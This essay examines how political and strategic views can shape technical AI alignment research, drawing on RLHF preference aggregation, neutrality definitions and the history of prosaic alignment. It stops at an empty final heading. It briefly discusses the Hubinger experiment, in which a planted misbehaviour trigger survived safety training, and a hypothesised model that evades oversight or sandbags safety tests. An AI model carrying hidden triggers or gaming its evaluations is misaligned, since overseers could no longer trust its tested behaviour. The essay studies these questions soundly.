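# Political and strategic commitments in technical AI alignment research, and how to keep them apart

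## What alignment research and macrostrategy are, and what a leak would be

Technical alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as intended. Most researchers in the field also hold views on the separate question of whether companies and governments should race to build more powerful AI, slow down or stop. Many have political loyalties too, but their findings have to be useful to people who share none of these views. The philosopher Dung points out in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that judgements about which systems are "aligned" influence what companies release, and may come to influence what governments regulate.

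Dung describes an experiment that illustrates the difficulty. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave if and only if a prompt contained a certain trigger, then applied the standard methods for making models behave. The hidden behaviour sometimes survived all of them. Suppose two researchers read this result, one who wants governments to pause AI development and one who thinks a pause would be a mistake. They can hardly dispute that the trigger sometimes still worked, but they may disagree about how far the result carries over to AI systems in which nobody has planted such behaviour. That is a technical question, and one experiment cannot settle it. If the supporter of a pause says the result carries over widely and the opponent says it hardly does, they may have weighed the evidence differently, or each may have given the answer that suits their side.

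### What alignment research includes

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, or what is good. These aims can differ, so Dung distinguishes technical alignment, which means building systems that robustly pursue their designers' goals, from ethical alignment, which means choosing the right goals. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever people use them for. Dung gives the example of a system that fails to win a video game. It may lack the skill, which is a capability failure, or it may have the skill but pursue another goal, which is misalignment.

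Sorting research projects into the two fields is harder than telling the two failures apart. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used alignment technique, people rank a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like those ranked highly. This training also makes models better at tests of cognitive performance. So the label "alignment" describes the researchers' purpose better than it describes all the effects of their work.

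Alignment work ranges from running experiments to something close to philosophy. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides it into empirical, conceptual and direct work. Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments that start from some existing notion of "aligned". Conceptual alignment research is "theoretical or judgement-driven work" on what the field is aiming for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes particular systems more aligned, for example through audits of their training data or supervision during training. Cotton-Barratt compares direct work to engineering and empirical research to science. He made the division to ask which parts of the work AI could take over, but it is just as useful for asking where a researcher's opinions might matter. He groups the design of benchmarks and metrics with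 conceptual work, although in practice researchers do it in the middle of their experiments and often find it the hardest part.

The trigger experiment includes more than one of these types. Training the models and counting how often the trigger still works is empirical. Deciding whether a planted trigger is a fair stand-in for deception that might arise on its own is conceptual, and counting outputs can't settle it.

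Conceptual work is harder to check, as several people who study automation have pointed out. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that experiments and formal methods can test, and he treats conceptual research as a separate category. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", and that AI agents could therefore produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending sabotage. They were writing about AI, but the same difficulty arises when people do the research, and it gives their other convictions more room to influence their answers.

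### Macrostrategy, and what it is not

80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, uses the word for a loose set of efforts to find neglected issues, rank priorities and work out what future to aim for, though it says there is "no single agreed term" for them. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* used it for the study of what is at stake in humanity's long-term future. The sense relevant to arguments about alignment is narrower and covers views on the large-scale course of AI development and what should be done about it, such as racing, pausing or relying on a particular company. 80,000 Hours estimates that only dozens of people work full-time on macrostrategy that bears on AI. People can hold views on it without having such a job, and three rival views were public in the autumn of 2026.

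On the first view, the country that leads in AI gains a decisive advantage, so slowing down is the greater danger. US President Donald Trump told reporters in September that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He did not want to cede the American edge to China (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026), and he favours minimal regulation for the same reason (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

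Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants developers to keep building AI, but more slowly. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for slowing down in some form, while those of Meta and Nvidia replied that each company should set its own pace.

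Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called in November for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as the protein-folding model AlphaFold, according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur on the same panel, objected that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state. People who worry about the same risks also disagree about stopping. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much, and reports that many people around her seem to weigh this differently.

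A political commitment is a stable view about how society should be ordered, or loyalty to a political side. A person on the left or the right could hold any of the three macrostrategic positions, but political commitments can still influence which one they hold. Hodak's objection, for example, concerns the state's power over citizens and not whether AI models are safe, so someone who cares a great deal about that power has a political reason to reject a pause whatever the experiments find. A macrostrategic position can also become a party's position if enough politicians take it up, and Hendrycks said that the American midterm elections had given politicians room to discuss a pause openly.

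Commercial interest is different again, because it is a stake rather than an opinion. An employee whose shares rise with a company's sales has that stake whether or not they have thought about where AI is heading. Outsiders easily confuse interests with strategic views. Days after Amodei's essay, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the companies' call was a safety pause or a strategic retreat, and Garekar notes that Trump and his allies dismissed such concerns as overblown or self-serving. Amodei argues openly that coordination would let companies slow down without giving up commercial advantage. A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it does not make the claim false, and a person can also hold a strategic view that costs them money.

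### The value-free ideal

Philosophers of science debated the role of values in research long before anyone applied the question to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes objectivity as the idea that value judgements, community bias and personal interests do not, or should not, influence scientific claims, methods and results. The value-free ideal is the more exact thesis that moral and political values should play no part in deciding whether to accept a scientific claim. It allows epistemic values, such as predictive accuracy and internal coherence, because they are signs that a theory is true.

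The ideal also doesn't forbid scientists to care about what they study. It depends on a distinction between choosing a question and justifying an answer. Dung, borrowing from earlier philosophers, puts the choice of topic, the use of results in policy and the rules of professional conduct in an "external stage" of science, and puts study design, data analysis and interpretation in an "internal stage". Values obviously belong in the external stage. The dispute is over whether they also belong in the internal one, and the border between the two is not sharp. For example, Big Questions Online's *What Role Do Values Play in Scientific Inquiry?* (2017) lists scientists' choice of methods among the things that almost everyone agrees values influence, whereas Dung counts study design as internal.

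Stegenga, in *Bias in science can and must be exposed*, defends the value-free ideal. He grants that many sciences are full of uncertainty and controversy, but holds that scientists can gradually strip away their prejudices by using the scientific method, and should do all they can to keep politics and ethics out of their research. He treats the ideal as something to work towards, so examples of biased scientists do not refute it. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, holds that moral and political values are logically necessary even in the internal stage, chiefly because of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. She quotes the philosopher Hugh Lacey's warning that without the ideal science would lose "all prospects of gaining significant knowledge", and replies that science would keep its objectivity and gain from more open discussion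 of what goes into its judgements.

Stegenga and Douglas disagree about whether a scientist may consider the moral consequences of an error, but neither defends believing a result because one would like it to be true. Their disagreement therefore matters less for alignment research than it might seem.

### Four points of entry

Values can enter a study when a researcher chooses the question, the method, the standard of proof and the conclusion, and the trigger experiment involved all four choices.

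Someone first had to decide that hidden misbehaviour was worth studying. People who expect AI systems to deceive their makers have an obvious reason to study it, but someone who expects the main harm to come from biased or abusive outputs would probably have chosen a different question.

The team then chose which safety techniques to try, and it planted the misbehaviour on purpose instead of waiting to see whether any would appear. Planting it guarantees that there is something to find and lets the team tell whether a technique has removed it, but the planted behaviour may differ from anything that would arise in ordinary training. A researcher could defend either design on technical grounds, so a reader cannot tell from the design alone whether strategic views influenced the choice.

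The standard of proof is the amount of evidence a researcher requires before accepting a claim. For example, it sets how often the trigger must still work before the researcher can say that safety training failed, and how many models, of what sizes, must show the effect before the researcher can say "language models" without qualification.

The conclusion comes last, and includes both what the researcher believes afterwards and what they write down. "Standard techniques sometimes fail to remove a planted behaviour" is close to the data. "Safety training does not work" goes well beyond the data, and "artificial set-ups like this have no bearing on real systems" goes just as far in the other direction. "Governments should pause AI development" is a policy recommendation, not a technical conclusion, though it can appear in the same paragraph as one.

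### Legitimate influence and leaks

A leak occurs when a political or strategic commitment influences a technical conclusion in a way the evidence does not justify. Choosing a topic because one cares about it is not a leak. Dung defends this practice on the grounds that many people entered alignment research because of their ethical beliefs, and that private citizens in a liberal society should have some room to try to improve the world whether or not the public agrees with them. Arguing for a policy is not a leak either, since Hendrycks can publicly call for a pause without altering any measurement. It is a leak when a supporter of a pause accepts that the trigger result extends to all AI systems because this helps their case, or when an opponent dismisses the result because it hurts theirs.

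Neither of these people need be dishonest, or even wrong. A conclusion that somebody reached for the sake of their side may happen to be true, and a careful researcher with no side may make a mistake. A leak is defined by how the belief came about, which also makes it hard to spot from outside. There is a leak if the researcher would have reached a different technical conclusion from the same evidence had their strategic views been different.

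So a match between people's strategic views and their technical conclusions is not enough to show a leak. Technical findings also influence strategy, as they should. Amodei writes that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and so that extra time would be worth having. His strategic view changed because his technical judgement changed. A strategic view and a technical conclusion can also have a common cause. Someone who is convinced by the theoretical arguments that alignment is difficult will tend to favour slowing down and to take the trigger result seriously, and both attitudes may be reasonable given their prior beliefs.

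The hard cases involve the method and the standard of proof. If Douglas is right, a researcher may be acting properly in asking for more evidence before declaring a system safe than before declaring it dangerous, since one error could do far more harm than the other. This is different from searching for flaws only in studies that undermine one's own side, though the two can look much the same in a written paper.

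### "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

The wish to keep politics out of technical discussion has a history in this community. Much alignment research, especially conceptual research, grew up around the internet forum LessWrong. One of the forum's best-known texts is *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published on 18 February 2007 (the date is given in the forum's later *[SEQ RERUN] Politics is the Mind-Killer*). He argues that people evolved to treat political arguments as matters of life and death, because being on the wrong side of one could get an early human killed. He writes that "arguments are soldiers", meaning that once people know which side they are on, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it. In his account, even scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work can lose that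 ability when a question becomes partisan.

Yudkowsky's main example comes from AI. Textbook discussions of nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier inference, used the puzzle of whether Richard Nixon was a pacifist, given that Quakers are, Republicans are not, and he was both a Quaker and a Republican. Yudkowsky asks what choosing Nixon achieved besides distracting readers and perhaps making Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He advises writers to avoid contemporary politics when making a point about science or rationality, and to use Louis XVI if the point is itself political.

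That advice is narrower than the title suggests. Yudkowsky says he is not asking anyone to be apolitical, or even to adopt Wikipedia's neutral point of view, and he calls politics an important domain to which individuals should apply their reason. The essay is about how people talk and does not discuss how to design a study or judge its results. Forum members have argued ever since about how far to take the advice; a 2012 post is titled "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer". The argument has also reached hiring. The research organisation Resolution withdrew a job offer because of the candidate's public political opinions, according to the candidate.

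Yudkowsky supports the mechanism with an evolutionary story and examples his readers will recognise, but no data. If he is right, excluding party politics would not be enough, because the mechanism operates wherever people take sides, including for or against a pause.

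## How political values enter the definition of alignment

Researchers can keep their loyalties out of technical work by defining the problem so that nobody has to take a side to work on it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the main attempt to do this.

### Intent alignment

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition doesn't require H's wishes to be good. Christiano compares the system to a human assistant. An assistant who buys apples because they think H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges, since the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property "intent alignment".

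Christiano's definition deliberately leaves out "the problem of figuring out which thing is right". He thinks the problems he excludes are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. But urgency is a strategic judgement, and someone who thinks the pressing danger is that AI will serve the wrong people would draw the boundary elsewhere. Christiano also admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise" and that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying". A person can want a cigarette and also want to give up smoking, and if H is a company or a country, its members will want different things.

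Soon after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano applied the idea to politics in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. If alignment research succeeds, he writes, developers will be able to decide whether their systems produce sexual content or comment on current events, and legislators can restrict those choices. He has personal opinions on such matters, but as an alignment researcher he advocates only that developers not deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. He also worries that if companies present very inoffensive chatbots as successes of alignment, people annoyed by them will turn against alignment research itself. Stephen Casper shares this worry in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, but disagrees that alignment research can be kept separate from near-term applications.

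### Gabriel's objection

Christiano's division of labour works only if engineers can build a system that follows any values and leave the choice of values to others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel calls this idea the "simple thesis" and doubts it.

Gabriel's main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. Consequentialist moral theories, which judge an act by how much good it produces, have the same structure. Theories based on rights do not, because a right rules out certain ways of treating a person however much others would gain. An engineer can subtract points for violating a right, but a large enough reward elsewhere will still outweigh the penalty. Engineers can also impose hard constraints, but he notes that they would have to specify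 these completely in advance, and that the trained system tends to respect them only approximately. So the training method makes some moral theories easier to build in than others.

If engineers instead let the system infer values from human behaviour, Gabriel argues, somebody still has to choose whose behaviour to use and whether to leave out people who behave badly. What people do also doesn't settle what they ought to do.

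Gabriel separates six things a system could be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Intent alignment is closest to expressed intentions. If a user asks for help with something that will hurt them, a system aligned with their intentions helps, while one aligned with their interests may refuse. Gabriel wants a fair way of choosing principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, and does not try to identify the correct moral theory.

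Gabriel says only that training methods "may influence" which values engineers can encode, and part of his argument is now out of date. In 2020 he wrote that theories requiring an agent to understand reasons were beyond most existing systems. Developers now train language models to consult written principles before answering, and a written principle can state a right. His more general claim, that the training method limits which values can be encoded, is better supported, because other researchers have since proved a version of it for the most common way of learning from human ratings.

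### Whose preferences the ratings drop

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater will prefer. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is e^(u(a)) / (e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b))), where u is the score and is the same for every rater.

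Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American high-school students on applying to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the well-off majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

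Suppose 80% of the raters are well off and prefer the answer without the grant, while the other 20% prefer the answer with it. The formula then gives the answer without the grant a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, and training pushes the chatbot towards it. Suppose also that leaving out the grant benefits each well-off student by 1 unit and harms each poorer student by 10. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the answer without the grant makes students worse off on average. The company doesn't learn this because its raters reported only which answer they preferred, not how much it mattered to them.

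Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two possible answers, the learned scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, so real training will only approximate this result. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore wins although a majority prefers blue, whereas in the grant example the method overrules a minority. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward model cannot serve raters with diverse preferences, and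 describes a setting in which training ignores the minority group completely.

The scores can also hide disagreement among raters. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared pairs of answers on which raters were split with pairs on which they agreed. The reward models scored one answer above the other by about the same margin in both cases, even when they were trained on every rater's label and not just the majority's.

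Technical work can fix some of this. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and in their tests a wide spread revealed conflicts between groups of ratings. But someone must still decide what the chatbot should tell the poorer 20%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that every such training objective "implicitly defines a collective decision rule". An engineer who uses the standard formula by default is therefore also choosing a voting rule, perhaps without having any view on voting rules.

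Researchers seldom discuss that choice. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no group of people whose values should count. The 82% figure partly reflects how they chose the papers, because they started from four well-known works on training with human feedback and collected papers that cited them. Whether a paper defined values was also a matter of judgement, and two readers agreed on it about 75% of the time.

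### Competing concepts of alignment

The word "alignment" covers aims that can conflict. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) distinguishes three concepts. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. The fear is that a very capable system would hide its aims until nobody could stop it.

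Suppose a recommendation system maximises clicks, as its designers wanted, but polarises its users. It has Task Reliability but lacks Social Judiciousness. Social Judiciousness is the concept with the most obvious political content, because people disagree about which trends are undesirable. The complaints that Jha and colleagues place under it include claims that models worsen inequality and oppression, and claims that models have "woke biases".

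Jha and colleagues' main example of a conflict is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. A researcher worried about misinformation will want to reduce it. A researcher worried about takeover may object that the same work makes models more competent, and that a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could better evade oversight or deliberately underperform in safety tests. Jha and colleagues list this as a question for future experiments and do not show that it happens, so the conflict is plausible, but nobody has yet measured its size.

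They consider the objection that the concepts mostly support each other in practice. They grant that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, helps with several of them, but reply that even outside testing can go wrong if the tester has another concept in mind. For example, an auditor might check whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the client was worried about demographic bias. They also deny that the disagreement is only about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must mostly think it unlikely, and evidence could in principle reduce that factual disagreement.

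Jha and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Keep policy goals, such as preventing humanity from gradually losing power, apart from the properties of models that an experiment measures.
- State disagreements about method openly, including how much speculation is acceptable.
- Say exactly what is being aligned and with what. Conferences should review the different subfields in separate tracks, with separate pools of reviewers.
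- Use narrower terms where they fit. An experiment on a current model's apparent preferences could be about "preference alignment", which leaves open what it implies about takeover.
- Tell policymakers which concept is at issue. The European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, but its discussion of audits does not distinguish the three concepts.

An author could do most of this in a few sentences. Separate reviewers are a more doubtful idea. Jha and colleagues cite a study that found researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite work from their own field. Specialist reviewers would know the methods better but would also be more likely to share an author's assumptions about which dangers are real.

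### Does harmlessness lean left?

Companies commonly train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Many studies report such a lean, and he attributes it mainly to post-training, when developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text.

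He argues that developers turn harmlessness into rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which he sees as expressions of liberal and progressive morality. He notes that conservatives may also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which companies' guidelines don't tell models to honour. Honesty, he argues, usually means following the best evidence or expert consensus, so an honest model will contradict people who deny climate change or the efficacy of vaccines. He describes such denial as more common on the far right. He also cites research in which making models more truthful increased their left lean. He concludes that neutrality is "neither feasible nor desirable", because it would mean relativism or indifference to harm, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

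The argument shows that these training goals have political content, but not that the content must lean left. Hagendorff says the guidelines omit loyalty and authority, and the companies that wrote them could have written different ones. "Avoid harm" does not favor either side on abortion, because opponents consider abortion a grave harm and supporters say the same of banning it. How far honesty tilts a model politically depends on which false beliefs a test covers. Developers can also train for balance directly. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was training its Claude models for "political even-handedness" while the US government campaigned against "woke AI".

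A model can be neutral without being indifferent. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Jonathan Stray (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, a model should consider the answers that an equal percentage of people on each side would say fairly include their perspective, and give the one with the highest percentage. Suppose 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of answer A, while 60% of both approve of answer B. Under this definition, the model should give answer B, although both answers have the same average approval.

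Stray's definition of neutrality permits a model to persuade people as long as both sides find the answer fair. He rejects a simpler definition, on which a neutral model never changes anyone's mind, because a model trained to have no effect on how people vote might hide facts or lie to stop a good argument from persuading a user. His definition also allows a model to describe a position fairly without endorsing it, which addresses much of Hagendorff's worry about giving false claims equal weight.

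The definition still depends on values. Somebody has to decide which topics are controversial and which sides to survey, and Stray defends equal approval as a democratic default, not as a scientific finding. But the definition does give researchers something to measure. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a definition of this kind using 208,152 evaluations of AI responses by 7,434 participants. *Position: Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) agrees with Hagendorff that complete neutrality is out of reach but argues that developers can approximate it, and Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) describes eight techniques for doing so.

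### Inside Llama 3.1 8B

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) looked for political slant inside a model as well as in its answers. It compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta: the base version, trained only to continue text, and the Instruct version, also trained with RLHF.

To measure partisanship in a model's internal activity, Tam trained a simple classifier on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. It learned to tell Republican from Democratic tweets by the numbers that the Instruct model produces at the eighteenth of its 32 layers. Given one random tweet from each party, the classifier would score the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time. Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and scored each version's activity on the same scale, where higher means more Republican.

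| | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Distinct features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |

The "features" in the last row are patterns of activity that a second program extracted from the same layer. Five of them corresponded to recognisable partisan content, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on President Biden. These five were active on some prompts in the base version and on none of the 84 in the Instruct version.

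The two versions also produced different text. The base version's text sided with the left on some issues and the right on others, calling abortion access "a right, not a privilege" but saying that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The Instruct version's text listed arguments from several sides. When Tam strengthened a partisan feature, the base version's text shifted to match it, while the Instruct version's text stayed balanced. The Instruct version still had the partisan structure, though. In earlier work, amplifying its whole partisan direction, rather than a single feature, had reversed the stances in its text. Tam concludes that RLHF disconnected the structure from the output without removing it.

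This is awkward for Hagendorff's argument because post-training made this model's text less partisan. Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from their questionnaires, which typically make a model agree or disagree with a statement and so rule out a balanced answer. Hagendorff concedes that many of the studies have poor methods but finds their number convincing. Having many studies is weaker evidence if most of them share the same flaw.

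Tam's results do not rule out a political lean. A model's answer may still lean when a user demands a yes or a no. In an experiment that Stray describes, people who discussed politics with chatbots instructed to include their "own subjective thoughts" became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden. Tam studied one small model and trained the measuring scale on its Instruct version, so the base version's scores do not translate directly into left and right. Tam also counted text as balanced if it presented several perspectives, but people on each side might still think it misrepresented theirs.

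### A slanted model and a slanted finding

A political slant in a model's outputs is a property of a product, while a slant in a researcher's findings concerns how a person reached a conclusion. Only the second would be a leak of politics into research, and neither is good evidence for the other. A progressive or a conservative researcher could correctly measure a left lean in a model, and the college chatbot would fail poorer students even if every engineer who built it wanted to help them.

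Researchers' political values can also leak into a study of a perfectly balanced model. A researcher could choose a forced-choice questionnaire in the hope of finding a political lean, or open-ended prompts in the hope of finding none. Either format is defensible, because people use chatbots in both ways. The researcher's values leak in if they run both and publish only the result they hoped for, or if they present one format's result as the whole truth because they like it.

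Hagendorff's paper shows how easily people confuse the claim that a model leans politically with the claim that the lean is a fault. Researchers can measure the lean, but whether it is a fault depends on what one thinks a chatbot should do. A researcher can accept Hagendorff's explanation of the lean and still want developers to remove it.

### A censor's toolkit

Under Christiano's definition, the operator can be anyone, including a censor. In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (ICML 2026), Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods are dual-use, meaning people can use them for harm as well as good. The techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

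Developers can control a model at several stages. Filtering the training data removes knowledge most thoroughly, but it takes enormous resources. Post-training takes fewer resources, and a developer can steer it by choosing sympathetic raters or rewriting the guidelines. Hidden instructions and output filters on the finished product take the fewest, and a company can change them at once, but they leave the model's knowledge intact.

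Most of the paper's cases come from China, where the regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The paper also describes two American cases. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model Grok, after which Grok's tone shifted, and the Trump administration pressured American companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion.

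Every kind of alignment suppresses some outputs, so Ball and Hackemann need a test for misuse. They count a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. They admit that societies disagree about the limits of free speech, and that a scientist's own background will influence the harder judgements. The cases show that governments and companies already use alignment methods for political ends, but leave open how much advances in alignment research would add, because a government can also simply ban a model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge.

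They do not want alignment research to stop, because unaligned systems can also do great harm. They ask for outside audits, competition between many models and better public understanding, and they want researchers to discuss misuse more seriously in their own papers. The AI researcher Andrew Critch goes further and holds that no technical safety work is socially neutral.

In the comments on *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, a reader raised a similar challenge, asking Christiano why he did not work on AI that serves humanity's overall values, since AI that obeys its designer could concentrate power in a few hands. Christiano answered that any method able to serve everyone's values could probably serve a small group's too. He wrote that people who dislike how AI strengthens their political opponents should oppose AI development itself "rather than hoping that no one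 can control AI". If he is right, researchers cannot prevent this misuse by choosing a better definition of alignment, but they can still anticipate it when they decide what to work on and what to publish.

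## How strategic views decide which research is done

Two alignment researchers can agree on every technical fact and still choose different projects because they expect the results to be used in different futures. Suppose agenda A improves safety methods for the kind of AI model companies sell today, and agenda B develops theory that will take many years to mature. If advanced AI comes soon, A is worth 10 and B is worth 1. If it comes late, A is worth only 2, since companies may have moved on to other designs by then, and B is worth 8.

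Let p be the probability that advanced AI comes soon. The expected value of A is 10p + 2(1 − p), and the expected value of B is p + 8(1 − p). They are equal when p is 0.4.

| Chance that advanced AI comes soon | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 3.8 |

A researcher who sees a 60% chance of advanced AI within a few years should work on A, and one who puts the chance at 20% should work on B. Both are letting a strategic view decide what they study, which is legitimate as long as they say so. If the first researcher writes "we expect advanced AI within a few years, so we study current models", readers can substitute their own forecast and redo the calculation. Calling A "the central problem of alignment" instead would hide how much of that judgement is a forecast.

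The influence becomes a leak when it changes the other numbers. Suppose the researcher at 20% is convinced that helping one particular AI company is the world's best hope, and that this company only wants A. If the researcher raises A's value in the late case from 2 to 6, A overtakes B. But that value is a technical judgement about how well today's methods would carry over to later systems, and nobody can check it until those systems exist.

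Choices of topic can also mislead people even when every paper is sound. If most researchers are 60% confident that approach A is better than approach B, the field will produce many results on A and few on B, and a newcomer may conclude from the shortage that B doesn't work.

The example leaves out that research on A might itself bring advanced AI closer. Richard Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers brought it closer in this way over the past decade.

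### From prosaic alignment to ChatGPT

Ngo claims that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did a lot to advance AI capabilities while describing the work as safety. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and he bases his history partly on his own memories.

Ngo summarises the community's original plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities. To judge a project by that standard, a researcher has to estimate its effects on both, often many steps into the future. He thinks this was only a background consideration at first. It came to matter much more as effective altruism gained influence in the field. Members of that movement try to do the most good they can and often justify projects directly by their consequences.

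Christiano then gave researchers a reason to work on ordinary machine learning. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back at his November 2016 essay of the same name. Christiano wrote that people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought that nobody would know how to align such a system, and that building it would not necessarily make the problem easier, so researchers should give this case priority. Prosaic alignment now means alignment research on systems built with current machine-learning methods, without new theory of intelligence. Its main rival was agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of goals, agency and rational choice, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pursued.

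The choice between them resembles the worked example, except that the assumption is "AGI will come from current methods" instead of "advanced AI will come soon". Ngo grants that Christiano's forecast has been right so far, since companies have come much closer to AGI without anyone needing to learn anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he thinks Christiano overlooked the possibility that researchers could use a deeper theory of intelligence to align systems that engineers had built without one. This is why Ngo now favours agent foundations.

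By about 2018, prosaic researchers had several proposals for scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges. But the researchers mostly worked on RLHF, which they described as a first step. They began with simple behaviours in toy environments, moved on to language models and eventually produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ngo writes that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came", referring to the better oversight that RLHF was supposed to lead to. He thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same engineering.

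Feedback is of little use to a model too weak to learn from it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the push to build the larger models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and argued that alignment research needed them. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the push internally, while Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate as an alignment method, supported it.

In 2021 OpenAI researchers were working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, one of the company's founding researchers, arguing that this was alignment work, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Someone on the team around then later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. ChatGPT's launch then drew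 many billions of dollars into AI.

Ngo gives a similar account of the other two companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model, Gopher, in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose language assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing such assistants to have something to align.

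### The overhang argument

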